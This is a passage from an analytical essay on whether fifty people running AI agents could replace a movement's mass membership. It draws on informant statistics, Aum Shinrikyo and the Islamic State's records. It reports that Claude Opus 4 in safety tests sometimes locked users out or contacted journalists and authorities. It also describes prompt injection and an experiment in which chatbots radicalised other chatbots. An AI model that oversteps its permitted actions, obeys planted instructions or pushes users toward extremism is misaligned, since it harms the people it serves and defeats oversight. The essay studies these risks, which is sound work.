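A group of a thousand has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of having no informants. A party of 50,000 has effectively no chance and should expect about 500 informants. The fifty people from the opening example, who give the rest of the work to AI agents, have a better than even chance of having none.

These assumptions favour small groups. Members don't turn informant independently, because one informant can bring in another, as when Malinovsky helped another Okhrana agent become editor of *Pravda*. The police can also raise *p* by putting much more effort into each member of a small group. To make the fifty as unlikely to be free of informants as the thousand, they would have to raise the chance of turning each person from 1 per cent to about 18 per cent.

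The case for substitution is therefore fairly strong in theory. These spies had ordinary human motives. Malinovsky wanted money and feared exposure of his criminal past, Azef wanted money, and Stakeknife's handlers gave him money and praise. The Okhrana had its own defectors with grudges, such as a French detective who went to work for Burtsev after it sacked him. An AI agent has no grudge and no family to threaten, and it cannot be bribed. If *p* were zero for every agent, a movement could add 10,000 of them without changing the figures in the table.

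### The provider as a witness

For rented models, *p* is clearly not zero, because the provider is an outsider that can keep a copy of everything the movement types. Malinovsky had to remember what he heard or wait for a chance to copy the files, whereas a provider's logs can be complete and searchable.

Providers don't read most of this material, and they don't report most of what they flag. In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent threat. After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its rules and told the Canadian government it would now refer such an account to the police. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second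 account after the ban.

So a ban is easy to get around, and a movement that used agents only for leaflets and bookkeeping might never trigger a referral. The logs are more dangerous to it later, because once the police have a suspect's name, they can ask a court for months of old conversations. US prosecutors quoted a suspect's ChatGPT prompts in 2025 when they charged him with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles.

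The model itself may also refuse the work, and in a few tests models have reported the user. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety tests, covers scenarios in which it found evidence of serious wrongdoing, had access to email and had instructions to act boldly. It sometimes locked users out of their systems or wrote to journalists and the authorities. These were artificial set-ups, and a movement's agents might never do anything similar. But if they did, the calculation above would be far too optimistic, because 10,000 copies of one model are not independent of one another, and a situation that leads one copy to report the group could lead all of them to do it.

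### What the agents read

An agent that answers the public's letters has to read text from strangers, some of whom may be police officers or rivals. In an attack called prompt injection, instructions hidden in a web page or an email can trick an agent into leaking files or doing the wrong task. Longer conversations could also shift how an agent behaves.

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of chatbots. One played a human character, and the other tried to make that character's beliefs more extreme. The researchers built 3,309 characters from real respondents to a large American survey, using details such as age, religion and politics. Both chatbots ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

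Each pair talked for 30 turns. In the "resonance" condition, the influencer worked on a belief that already mattered to the target, such as the belief that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being. In the "persuasion" condition, it pushed a belief that the target considered unimportant, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Control pairs discussed the same beliefs neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how the target felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war for the belief. They kept these questions out of the conversation history so that the answers could not affect later turns.

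The targets became more extreme than the controls on all six measures in both conditions. The increase in support for violent protest under persuasion was small and appeared only after about ten turns. Resonance had the stronger effect throughout, even after the researchers subtracted the change in each control group. Its effect also spread to related beliefs, while unimportant beliefs stayed comparatively stable. The influencers tried several tactics, including flattery, emotional support and unverified claims, but none worked best on every measure.

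A small chatbot saying that it would go to war over job satisfaction doesn't show that an agent would act on such a view. Rewording the question about war also changed the results. Some targets replied that they were AIs with no money or time to give, but excluding those replies didn't alter the overall pattern, and two other open models behaved similarly. Seckin and colleagues did not test whether the new positions would survive a counterargument.

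They also didn't try to turn a target against a belief it already held, which is what the police would most want to do to a movement's agents. Their results suggest a different risk, because the doctrine an agent already "holds" was the easiest to push further, and a movement would presumably set up its agents with its own doctrine. An agent that spends weeks corresponding with the angriest supporters might start to promise or encourage violence that the leaders don't want. The leaders Shapiro describes had this trouble with human members, but a movement can wipe an agent's memory and start again if it notices the change in time.

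### Running the model privately

A movement could avoid most of the risk from providers by running an open-weight model on its own machines. People have already retrained many of these models to refuse fewer requests. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, but that probably matters little for translation or keeping accounts.

Running the agents on a private machine doesn't remove the other risks. They can still fall for a planted message, and the radicalisation experiment used open-weight models. Somebody could also have tampered with a model's files before the movement downloaded them, and fifty people without a specialist would struggle to find out. The agents' posts, emails and payments still pass through companies that keep records, and police can use AI personas to talk to the agents. The logs are now also on the movement's own disks, where police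 can find them in a raid and any member with a password can copy them.

### Fewer people, worse betrayals

That last risk is probably the most serious. An ordinary member of a mass party might know a dozen names and one meeting place. If fifty people run 10,000 agents, each supervises about 200 and can hand over complete records of what those agents did. On a shared system, one person could copy the whole movement's records.

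If each member has a 1 per cent chance of being an informant, the party of 50,000 has about 500 informants and the group of fifty has, on average, half of one. The smaller group loses as much information on average if each of its informants reveals a thousand times more. This is plausible because the typical informant in the mass party is a branch member, while one among the fifty can open every file. The smaller group's loss would also come all at once. It has about a three in five chance of leaking nothing, but otherwise it may lose everything. The mass party always leaks but usually carries on, as the Bolsheviks did with Malinovsky on their Central Committee.

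Members who leave are a danger too, even if they never spoke to the police while they belonged. A mass party loses disillusioned members all the time with little effect, but anyone who leaves the fifty reduces the human membership by 2 per cent and knows a large share of the secrets. This gives the leaders a strong motive to stop anyone from leaving. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed some members who tried to leave.

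The fifty could limit the damage by letting each person see only the records of their own agents. But then nobody could check what the other members' agents were doing, and the leaders would again have to choose between security and control.

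## Aum Shinrikyo, 1987 to 1995

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect that wanted to rule the country. By 1995 it had about ten thousand followers in Japan, roughly a billion dollars, several trained scientists and a full set of "ministers". That March it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and within months the police had arrested nearly all its leaders. Few movements have more closely resembled the fifty well-equipped believers in the opening example, but Aum never came close to governing.

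### From yoga school to shadow government

Chizuo Matsumoto was a nearly blind acupuncturist who had failed the entrance exam for the University of Tokyo. In 1984 he opened a yoga centre in Tokyo with about fifteen followers. In 1987 he renamed the group Aum Shinrikyo, roughly "Aum supreme truth", and called himself Shoko Asahara. *In the Wake of Aum* (Shimazono 1995) traces much of his early teaching to an established new religion he had belonged to, which promised freedom from bad karma and taught yoga and psychic powers. Asahara added his own mission, saying that the god Shiva had appeared to him on a beach in 1985 and appointed him to lead the armies of the gods and build an ideal society.

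He also took the idea of Armageddon from Nostradamus and the Book of Revelation. At first he taught that 30,000 enlightened monks and nuns could prevent it. Recruitment fell far short, and he began to say that only Aum's people would survive. Eventually he decided Aum should bring the catastrophe forward. The US State Department's *Aum Supreme Truth (Aum)* (2000) gives the sect's aim as taking over Japan and then the world.

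Most followers were lay people who kept their homes and jobs. The renunciates cut off their families, gave Aum everything they owned and lived in its communes. They were Aum's cadres, and their numbers grew quickly:

| Date | Followers in Japan | Renunciates |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1,300 (July) | 30 (December) |
| 1988 | 2,300 (July) | 117 (December) |
| End of 1989 | 4,000 | 390 |
| Spring 1995 | 10,000 | 1,114 |

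The figures up to 1989 come from *オウム真理教* (2012), the revised Japanese edition of *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security. The 1995 figures come from Shimazono, who took the number of followers from Aum's own claim and the number of renunciates from a list the police found. Three quarters of the people on that list were in their twenties or thirties.

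Aum may have had more followers in Russia, where it began work in 1991, than in Japan. A committee of the Russian parliament put the number at 35,000, plus 5,500 full-time monks, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). That is probably too high, since the matching figure for Japan was 18,000, almost twice what Aum claimed there. Aum broadcast for an hour a day on a big state radio station, reportedly for $800,000 a year. It recruited mainly students, and its application form reportedly listed subjects they could choose to pursue, starting with physics, chemistry and biology.

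The same Senate staff report puts Aum's net worth at about $4 million in 1989 and more than $1 billion in 1995. Some of the money came from renunciates' property. Aum also charged new followers thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood, and it ran ordinary businesses, including a travel company. A computer retailer it owned was still earning about $65 million a year in the late 1990s, while Asahara was in jail.

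By 1994 the leadership had organised itself as a government with twenty departments. Hideo Murai, a physics graduate who had left a job at Kobe Steel, was minister of science and technology. Kiyohide Hayakawa, an engineer who did much of Aum's buying abroad, was minister of construction. Asahara's wife ran the postal ministry, and his third daughter headed his secretariat. In June 1994 Aum formally announced its own government with Asahara as "sacred ruler", according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

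### The election

Aum sought power through an election before it tried force. In 1989 Asahara told a senior follower to prepare to turn the sect into a military organisation, but he then put this off because the parliamentary election due in February 1990 might give him control of Japan without an attack. If he lost, he would take the defeat as a sign from the gods to go ahead with destruction.

Aum put up 25 candidates, including Asahara and most of the leadership. Its followers campaigned with balloons and soft toys. Asahara predicted victory but got 1,783 votes out of about 500,000 in his district, less than 0.4 per cent, and every other candidate also lost. Former members told the Senate subcommittee's staff that not all his followers had voted for him. The campaign cost about $7 million. Aum also lost some of its cadres, because many renunciates who had left the communes to canvass saw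 the outside world again and went home.

Japanese experts on the sect told the Senate staff that this defeat was the final turning point. It hardened Asahara's view that ordinary people were not worth saving. But Aum had already killed four people by then, and Shimazono traces the violence to beliefs Aum held from the start, including the worship of its leader and a reading of Buddhism that permitted violence as a means.

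### Killing critics and defectors

The first death was that of a follower who accidentally drowned during training in September 1988. Aum was seeking legal status as a religion at the time, and its leaders secretly burned the body to avoid a scandal. A friend of the dead man had seen what happened, and when he wanted to leave a few months later, Asahara had him strangled. In a sermon in April 1989, Asahara taught a doctrine that justified such killings. He said an enlightened person may kill someone who is accumulating bad karma, because death saves the victim from a worse rebirth.

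In November 1989, six Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented followers' families, his wife and their one-year-old son. Sakamoto had discovered, among other things, that Kyoto University had never tested Asahara's blood, contrary to Aum's claim. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a young doctor who took part in the murders, was depressed afterwards. Asahara had him shut for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, where recordings of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Two decades later, Nakagawa told Danzig's team that the confinement had strengthened his trust in Asahara and that no later act of violence had troubled him.

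Davidson and colleagues hope that human followers will refuse the worst orders, but Aum is evidence against that hope. One participant said at his trial that Asahara always assigned each crime to several people at once. They watched each other, and each assumed that somebody else would object if it was really wrong. The members who obeyed had already given up their homes, families and savings, and Aum killed some who resisted.

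### Matsumoto and the subway

After the election Asahara ordered work on biological weapons. In 1990 members drove trucks around Tokyo spraying what they believed was a deadly toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace and other targets. Nobody fell ill or noticed the attacks. Asahara had meanwhile summoned his followers to a remote island to escape the coming disaster. About a thousand people came, and many of them became renunciates on the spot, so the operation succeeded in recruiting members even though the attacks failed. More biological attacks in 1993 also harmed no one.

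The chemical programme did kill people. On the night of 27 June 1994, members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, beside a building housing three judges who were about to rule in a land dispute involving Aum. Seven residents died at the time and more than 500 people were hurt. The judges fell ill and the court postponed its ruling, so Matsumoto was probably the only one of Aum's mass attacks to achieve its immediate purpose.

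In February 1995 Aum kidnapped and killed a Tokyo notary. Its leaders learned that the police were planning a raid and decided to create a diversion. On the morning of 20 March, five members released sarin on trains converging on Kasumigaseki, the station that serves Japan's government ministries. Thirteen people had died by the time of Danzig's study, and about 6,000 needed hospital treatment.

The subway attack barely delayed the police. Two days later, some 2,500 officers raided 25 of Aum's sites, and by September police had arrested 398 followers, according to the Senate subcommittee. They found Asahara in May, hidden in a box behind a wall with $106,000 in cash. Courts sentenced thirteen members to death, and Japan hanged all of them in 2018.

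### Why so much of it failed

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed and wrote to members of Aum's inner circle, several of them on death row. The prison limited interviews to an hour and banned recordings, and the head of the biological programme refused to talk. Between the two editions of their study, Danzig's team also had to revise its estimate of how much sarin Aum could produce. Still, nobody else has learned as much from the people who worked on the weapons.

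They blame secrecy for a good part of the failure. Aum could not advertise for experts, so it chose from believers it already trusted and gave jobs to whoever seemed closest to qualified. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained on viruses but worked on bacteria. Fear of discovery also led Aum to build equipment it could have bought, and it usually built it badly. When something failed, Endo blamed the machinery and others blamed Endo, and they could not easily ask an outsider who was right.

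Bleek points out in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves. This kept the crimes secret, but it meant the same few people had to handle the research, the management and the killings. Rank made things worse. Endo owed his high position largely to his religious standing and fundraising, and his programme continued despite repeated failures. Masami Tsuchiya, the most capable chemist, was quiet and junior. When he objected that a colleague's method was worse than his own, Murai reprimanded him and he had to use it anyway.

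Asahara's followers took his orders for the will of a god, so nobody could correct him. He set impossible deadlines, which led to accidents, and his enthusiasms drew the group into unrelated projects. Members studied giant mirrors in space, went to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines, and bought a 500,000-acre Australian sheep farm, hoping to mine uranium. According to Bleek, Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

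The last reason is that the biological work depended on practical skill, which Endo did not gain from reading the scientific literature. Danzig spoke of needing a "hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Present AI probably weakens this finding, since the best model in the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) answered practical laboratory questions better than most of the expert virologists who took it, though good answers do not give anyone manual skill.

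Aum's failures should not be very reassuring, because it kept going after each one and fixed some of its mistakes. Nakagawa thought it would have reached mass production within a few more years. But Aum is a single, very strange case, which makes it a limited basis for generalizing. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how military manuals still use it as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism.

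### What AI agents would have changed

Translation is the easiest job to hand over to AI agents. Aum preached mainly in Japanese and Russian, and agents could have translated every sermon into twenty languages for very little money. Aum would still have had to pay for airtime, and a larger foreign following probably would not have helped it much, since followers in Russia could not vote in Japanese elections.

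AI agents could have done most of the paperwork for Aum's purchases. Hayakawa travelled to Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995 and spent 180 days there. The Australian farm required two new companies, a geologist and a set of mining leases. Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult's Secret Search for Laser Weapons* describes an Aum buyer who negotiated with a Californian manufacturer for about two weeks over an industrial laser. Explaining that purchase was harder than completing the forms, because the seller wanted to know what the laser was for and the answers from Aum's science minister only raised more questions.

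Aum could have run its businesses with fewer people by using AI agents, but it already seems to have been good at making money, given its billion dollars. Its renunciates also gave it their savings as well as their labour, and AI agents would have had no savings to give.

Agents might have helped Aum most with planning, but they probably would have made little difference. Any competent planner would have advised Asahara to abandon the earthquake machine and warned him that he would lose the election. But he overruled his own followers when they objected to the campaign, and a man who claimed to be the only fully enlightened person in his movement was not likely to defer to software. The software might also have endorsed his plans, since chatbots tend to agree with their users.

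Better propaganda is unlikely to have changed the election result either, because voters had already heard a lot about Aum. A national weekly had run seven articles on how the group treated followers and their families, and Aum's best-known critic had disappeared with his wife and child. More leaflets would have reminded voters of a group they already disliked.

People would still have done the physical work. About a hundred members helped build and run the sarin plant, which never worked as intended, and ten, including the drivers, carried out the subway attack.

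### No route from massacre to government

Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that, with better preparation, the subway attack could have killed tens of thousands of people, many of them civil servants. Even if the attack had gone as Aum hoped, Japan would still have had an army, a police force in every prefecture and millions of officials and taxpayers. None of them would have had any reason to take orders from Asahara, and most would have wanted him executed.

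Aum's twenty ministries governed just over a thousand people in communes. The group had no soldiers it could call out, no trade union and no seat on any important council, whereas the Bolsheviks had a majority in the Petrograd Soviet and a garrison that did not oppose them.

Asahara prophesied that a war between Japan and the United States would destroy most of Japan's big cities around 1997. In a video message days after the subway attack, he said that reviving the nation after its collapse was one of Aum's goals. The ministries were therefore meant for a country whose own government had already collapsed. Lenin had also waited for a collapse, but Russia was losing a war and running short of bread, while Japan was one of the richest and most stable countries in the world. Some Japanese officials feared that Aum meant to hasten the collapse by provoking the war. Even if it had done so, the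 survivors would have needed some reason to turn to Aum.

A group can kill people without anyone's consent, but to govern it needs the consent of many people, from the clerks who process tax demands to the people who pay them. AI agents could do the clerks' work. If Aum had staffed all twenty of its ministries with excellent software, its administration would have been very efficient, but it would still have had no public that consented to its rule.

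### Why the police were slow

The police had many warnings. Parents complained about Aum from 1989. Investigators found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' home. In 1990 Kazuaki Okazaki, one of the murderers, who had fled with $1.5 million of the sect's money, sent the police a map of where the bodies were and offered to confess in return for a lighter sentence. Japan had no plea bargaining, and his offer led to no arrests. After the gas attack in Matsumoto, the police first suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home. In January 1995 an American analyst, Kyle Olson, judged that Matsumoto had been a terrorist rehearsal and that the next attack would come in the Tokyo subway.

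The law was one obstacle to investigating Aum. Tokyo recognised it as a religious corporation in August 1989, after its followers picketed the officials in charge. The authorities could not investigate a recognised religion's "religious activities or doctrine", and they read those words very broadly. There was also no law against making sarin. Tatsuo Kainaka, a prosecutor who led the Aum investigations, described the gaps in an interview reproduced in Facts and Details' *Trials of Aum Shinrokyo Cult Members and Fate of the Cult*. When investigators caught a senior member in a car park with parts for automatic rifles, they found no weapons charge that fitted, so they accused him of unlawful entry.

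Kainaka also admitted, "Nobody imagined a religious organization would try to destroy the government." Investigators did not learn that Aum had ministries until they read a follower's floppy disks after the subway attack.

Even this half-hearted policing did some good. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, Aum assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. In 1995, fear of another raid prompted the sarin attack, but it also led Aum to use a hurried, impure batch, which probably saved many lives.

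Better intelligence might not have shown how dangerous Aum was. Danzig and colleagues point out that an informant who saw only the uranium project would have called Aum crazy and basically harmless, while one who saw only the chemical programme would have called it formidable. A movement that relied on AI agents would be even harder to assess, because it would have fewer anxious parents and fewer defectors like Okazaki. The police would have to depend more on physical traces and records, and on someone examining them. In the summer of 1993, neighbours of Aum's Tokyo headquarters complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling from the air. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

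## The Islamic State's offices and media operation

Aum's twenty ministries governed about a thousand people. At its height in 2015 and early 2016, the Islamic State governed millions, in a part of Iraq and Syria about as large as the United Kingdom. It had departments, provinces, payrolls and many forms, so its records show much better how many people a movement needs once it governs, and what it needs them for.

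The group grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which renamed itself the Islamic State of Iraq in 2006. It captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014 and later that month proclaimed a caliphate, a state that claims authority over all Muslims. It lost Baghuz, the last Syrian village it held, in March 2019.

### The paper trail

Armies, journalists and researchers have collected the group's papers. Aymenn Jawad al-Tamimi, an independent researcher, keeps a large online archive of them. New York Times reporters carried thousands of pages out of Iraq, and these became the ISIS Files project at George Washington University. US forces captured two staff spreadsheets with tens of thousands of entries. Milton (2021) analysed the spreadsheets in *Structure of a State* for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy.

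Forgeries circulate, so Milton compared the spreadsheets with al-Tamimi's separate collection. One document in that collection lists 22 men who moved from other departments into the army. Milton found 18 of them in the payment records, with the same names, birth years and identity numbers. Earlier rosters show signs that commanders invented "ghost soldiers" to pocket the extra pay, so these records may include some too.

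The movement kept careful records long before it had a state. RAND's *An economic analysis of the financial records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq* (2010) found a hierarchical bureaucracy in Anbar province in 2005 and 2006 that tightly controlled its money, which came largely from crime. RAND's *Foundations of the Islamic State* (2016) covers documents such as reimbursement requests and lists of recruits' skills. According to RAND's summary, quoted in Democracy Digest's *How to understand and 'throttle' ISIS*, the group had a simple template for administering captured places, which included "farming the local economy for revenue". *The Islamic State's Department of Soldiers* (Whiteside, Elallame and colleagues, 2021) found that proclaiming the caliphate pushed all the group's departments towards the routines of a state.

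### Sixty thousand names

The two spreadsheets contain 60,545 different identity numbers for late 2016. Only 25 of these belong to provinces that were wholly in Syria, so Milton thinks the lists cover little more than the Iraqi part of the organisation. Nobody knows whether the Syrian part was bigger or smaller.

About 13,000 of the men on the payroll were dead and 3,900 were detainees, though it is unclear who held them. That leaves almost 43,000 apparently active men in Iraq, at a time when the group was already losing ground. The payroll also supported about 167,000 wives, children and other dependants.

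A November 2016 memo, which may have been only a proposal, describes how a recruit became an employee. A local office took him on, and after 30 days he could pledge allegiance, receive a number and start drawing a salary. Most numbers began with a code for one of 19 provinces. Foreign arrivals also filled in a form where they could ask for an administrative job or say whether they preferred to be a fighter or a suicide bomber.

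The group called its departments diwans, an old Arabic word for a government office. In July 2016 it released a video presenting fourteen of them, with branches in every province. Milton could match 32,502 men to a diwan. Of these, 81 per cent were in the Diwan of Soldiery, which ran the army, and about 6,000 worked in the other thirteen. Another 19,000 men had no clear department, but many were probably soldiers, so the army's real share may have been higher.

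More than half of the 6,000 worked in law and order. Almost 1,900 were ordinary police, who ran checkpoints, directed traffic, searched houses for the courts and looked into residents' complaints. Another 625 worked in internal security, which hunted for spies. The religious police, or Hisbah, had 533 men, who enforced rules on beards, cigarettes, women's clothes, shop hours during prayers and keeping pigeons on roofs. Women also served as teachers and religious police, but the lists contain only men.

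By contrast, the treasury had 81 people, so the Islamic State assigned far more of its staff to making people obey than to managing its finances.

### Wages and revenue

Members earned little. In 2006 the group's predecessor paid an unmarried man in Anbar about $41 a month, plus roughly $20 for each dependant, according to Mahajan's *Financial Records of al Qa'ida in Iraq*. Per person, that was less than half the provincial average. Documents from the caliphate put a fighter's basic pay at around $50 a month, with extra for wives and children. At the end of 2015 the treasury in Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, cut fighters' pay by half. Like Aum's renunciates, members were therefore giving the movement much underpaid labour.

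Al-Tamimi published the best single account of revenue, a monthly budget for the Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor from the turn of 2014–15. Income was about $8.4 million, with 45 per cent from confiscations, 28 per cent from oil and gas, and 24 per cent from taxes. Spending was about $5.6 million, of which fighters' pay and military bases took 63 per cent and media less than 3 per cent.

One month in one oil-rich province isn't representative of the whole caliphate. Ledgers that the New York Times found in Iraq suggest that taxes on trade and farming earned about six times as much as oil. But the group could confiscate houses, tax wheat harvests or sell oil only while it controlled the territory.

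The leaders also checked up on their staff. Both the army and the department for captured goods had oversight committees, and a personnel office tracked fighters who overstayed their leave. As Shapiro warned, such records can fall into enemy hands. This risk was mostly tolerable while the Islamic State held cities, but its enemies got the records when it lost the cities.

### The people who stayed on

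The 6,000 administrators could not have run everything themselves. The health department had 241 men on the Iraqi list, while Mosul alone had well over a million inhabitants and several hospitals. Most of the doctors, nurses, teachers, water engineers and rubbish collectors had done the same jobs before the Islamic State took over.

Many public employees had little choice about working for the Islamic State. The New York Times later reported that soon after taking Mosul, the group ordered civil servants back to their old offices, then called their supervisors. Officials in the agriculture directorate went back to work under new bosses. The group told doctors and lecturers who had fled that they would lose their property if they did not return, and al-Tamimi's archive includes an order to confiscate the property of people who had left the group's territory. For about a year, the Iraqi government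 kept paying many of the public employees in Mosul, and so funded much of the caliphate's administration.

The group took land from people who had fled or whom it had evicted, and let others farm it for rent, tax or a share of the harvest. Milton points out that people like these farmers could work for the caliphate, and even receive money from it, without being members.

Nobody has a reliable total for these workers, but they probably far outnumbered the 6,000. It is hard to tell who worked out of fear and who wanted a wage or cared about their patients. The Bolsheviks had also relied on the old government's officials, but the Islamic State's arrangement was even simpler, with a few trusted members supervising a large staff that it had not recruited. The need to watch people who worked under threat helps to explain the number of police.

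### How the media office worked

The Islamic State's propaganda attracted far more attention abroad than its land registers did. Winter, a researcher who counted the group's propaganda output for years, and Milton both describe a media operation under strict central control. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Milton 2018) draws on thirteen internal documents that US forces captured in Afghanistan. The documents appear to be general training material for bureaus everywhere.

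The Diwan of Central Media set the rules. It had its own outlets, including a newspaper, a radio station, video studios and the Amaq news agency. The group never publicly admitted that Amaq belonged to it, but its internal documents list the agency as an official institution. News organisations often quoted Amaq's claims of responsibility for attacks.

Each province had a media bureau, which filmed events and sent the footage to the centre. The bureau also had to reach people nearby, and the central office recommended four teams for this work, which required people who could carry things around a town. One team delivered material to soldiers and residents, another ran street kiosks, a third put up posters and the fourth worked with the radio station.

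A bureau needed permission to publish anything online. It submitted drafts through three private chat groups, where central officials reviewed the work, sent back corrections and approved the final version. They would reject a video shot with only one camera or a photo report showing the wrong flag. They also told bureaus to cut any scene in which a condemned man recited the Muslim profession of faith, and advised staff to "avoid innovation because it is mostly the main cause of mistakes".

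Every month a committee marked the videos out of 100. The idea and script counted for 30 points, the filming for 30, and the editing and graphics for 40. The committee marked 34 videos from April and May 2016, of which 14 scored at least 70 and two scored below 35. The ten best went into a short film that the group released to the public. Milton suspects this encouraged competition between bureaus, though no prizes or penalties appear in the documents.

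The media department had only about 140 men on the Iraqi payroll in 2016, but army units and several other departments had their own media staff. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Battlefront to Cyberspace*, based on records and interviews from eastern Syria in 2018, lists oversight across departments among the central office's main duties. Unpaid supporters abroad also helped. One woman in Missouri posted the group's material through as many as 97 accounts.

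### The output and its fall

Winter (2015), in *Documenting the Virtual 'Caliphate'*, collected everything the official outlets released between 17 July and 15 August 2015. He recorded 1,146 separate batches of propaganda, or 38 a day. In a later comparison, he used a lower total of 892 for the same period because he left out claims of attacks that the news bulletins repeated. About 760 of the 892 were photo essays or videos. Milton (2018), in *Down, but Not Out*, counted a similar 754 visual releases in August 2015, so the figures seem reliable.

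Iraqi bureaus produced 380 of those items. If their department also had about 140 people then, it released fewer than three items per person in a month. Its staff also had to film at the front, put up posters and look after kiosks, which may explain why that figure seems low for a famous propaganda operation.

*Apocalypse, Later* found that output in early 2017 was about half its mid-2015 level. Milton found a partial recovery in late 2016, then a long decline to 44 visual releases in June 2018, 94 per cent below the peak. Winter repeated his census in May and June 2019 and found 127 items of all kinds (*Daesh Propaganda, Before and After Its Collapse*, 2019). Only about 28 were photo essays or videos, and most of the rest were text.

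The subjects also changed. In 2015 more than half the items showed civilian life, such as markets, farms, schools, road repairs and religious festivals. In 2019 none did, because the group no longer had any towns to film. The group's offices had supplied much of the media operation's material.

It is harder to say how much each cause contributed to the fall in output. The group lost its safe places to work, its communications and many of its specialists. It announced the deaths of 100 media workers between July 2015 and mid-2018, including 20 in the first quarter of 2016. Some died in air strikes aimed at them, but others may have died filming or fighting at the front. Twitter and other platforms removed accounts faster. Winter also thinks a group in hiding had good reasons to publish less, because photographs can reveal a location. In *Branding a Caliphate in Decline*, Nanninga (2019) found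 a strong correlation between the group's growing troubles and its video output, which fits all these explanations.

It is also unclear how much the fall in output mattered. People continued to carry out attacks in the group's name as its output shrank, and Milton suggests that a group with a well-known brand may not need to release hundreds of new items a month. His data can't show whether more propaganda brought in more recruits.

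### Recruiters who worked one to one

Winter noted in 2015 that the group used Twitter as its main platform for propaganda but relied for recruitment on private messaging, where people could have long conversations. These conversations took a lot of labour. The same year, the New York Times described how supporters of the group had befriended a lonely 23-year-old Sunday school teacher in rural Washington State online. They spent thousands of hours talking to her over more than six months, and sent her chocolate and headscarves. She had told them about her life and her doubts by the time her grandmother found out and confronted the main contact.

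Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian who moved to Syria in 2015, shows what a single recruiter could do from a distance. He became known at home after appearing in a beheading video, and he used Facebook and Telegram to recruit other Malaysians, raise money and encourage attacks. On 28 June 2016 a grenade wounded eight people at a bar in Puchong, near Kuala Lumpur. Police said the attackers had acted on Wanndy's instructions, and it was the first attack in Malaysia that police attributed to the Islamic State.

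Much of Wanndy's work was talking to people and giving instructions, which he could do from a phone thousands of miles away. But he also spoke as a Malaysian who had given up his life at home to join the caliphate, and his followers knew his name and face. It is difficult to tell whether the work he did by phone or his personal example mattered more. A drone strike killed him in Raqqa in April 2017.

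### What destroyed the caliphate

The caliphate fell because several armies took its territory. A US-led coalition bombed it from 2014, while Iraqi troops, Kurdish-led forces and the Syrian government with its Russian and Iranian allies fought it on the ground. Iraqi forces retook Fallujah in June 2016 and Mosul in July 2017. In Syria, the group lost Raqqa and its strongholds along the Euphrates later that year, and by early 2019 its last few thousand fighters and their families were surrounded in Baghuz.

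The Islamic State's payroll records are good evidence that a shortage of clerks did not cause its defeat. The records continue until May 2017, seven months into the battle for Mosul, and show that the personnel offices were still dissolving divisions and moving their men into new ones, even as the number of active men in most divisions shrank. The group was also transferring people from civilian departments to the front, which it probably would not have done if paperwork had been its main problem. It still had editors when it lost its territory, and more staff in the personnel or media offices would not have stopped air strikes or retaken cities.

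### The inventory of jobs

The headcounts below come from Milton and cover men on the Iraqi payroll in late 2016. The last column sorts the work using the categories from the opening table of members' jobs, with the main kind first. This sorting is a rough judgement based on what each department did.

| Department or group | Tasks | Approximate headcount | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiery | Fighting, training, supplies, planning | 26,500 | Physical; some information |
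| Judgment and Grievances | Courts, ordinary police | 2,130 | Personal authority; physical |
| Public Security | Finding spies, arrests | 625 | Information; physical |
| Education | Schools, training institutes | 620 | Personal authority; information |
| Hisbah | Religious patrols, punishments | 530 | Physical; personal authority |
| Services | Roads, water, electricity | 385 | Physical |
| Alms | Assessing, collecting and distributing the religious tax | 365 | Information; personal authority |
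| Prison workers | Guarding prisoners | 325 | Physical |
| Preaching and Mosques | Sermons, religious teaching | 320 | Personal authority |
| Health | Hospitals, clinics | 240 | Physical; personal authority |
| Agriculture | Leases, rents, harvests | 230 | Information; physical |
| Resources | Oil, gas and minerals | 215 | Physical |
| Real Estate | Registering and assigning seized homes | 160 | Information |
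| Media | Filming, editing, distribution | 140 | Information; physical |
| Spoils and Plunder | Accounting for, storing and selling captured goods | 135 | Information; physical |
| Communications Committee | No details recorded | 100 | Unclear |
| Treasury | Accounts, payments | 80 | Information |
| Online recruiters | Private conversations, instructions | Unknown | Information; personal authority |
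| Residents who stayed on | Hospitals, schools, utilities, farms, offices | Unknown, probably many thousands | Mostly physical; some information |

The departments that mainly handled information had about 1,700 men, roughly one in twenty of those working in the table's departments with known headcounts. This certainly understates the amount of office work, because the army had its own clerks and planners, and residents filled in many of the caliphate's forms under orders. But even if the true share was several times higher, most people on the payroll were there to fight, stand guard, make arrests or do repairs.

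## Trials of AI agents as an organisation's staff

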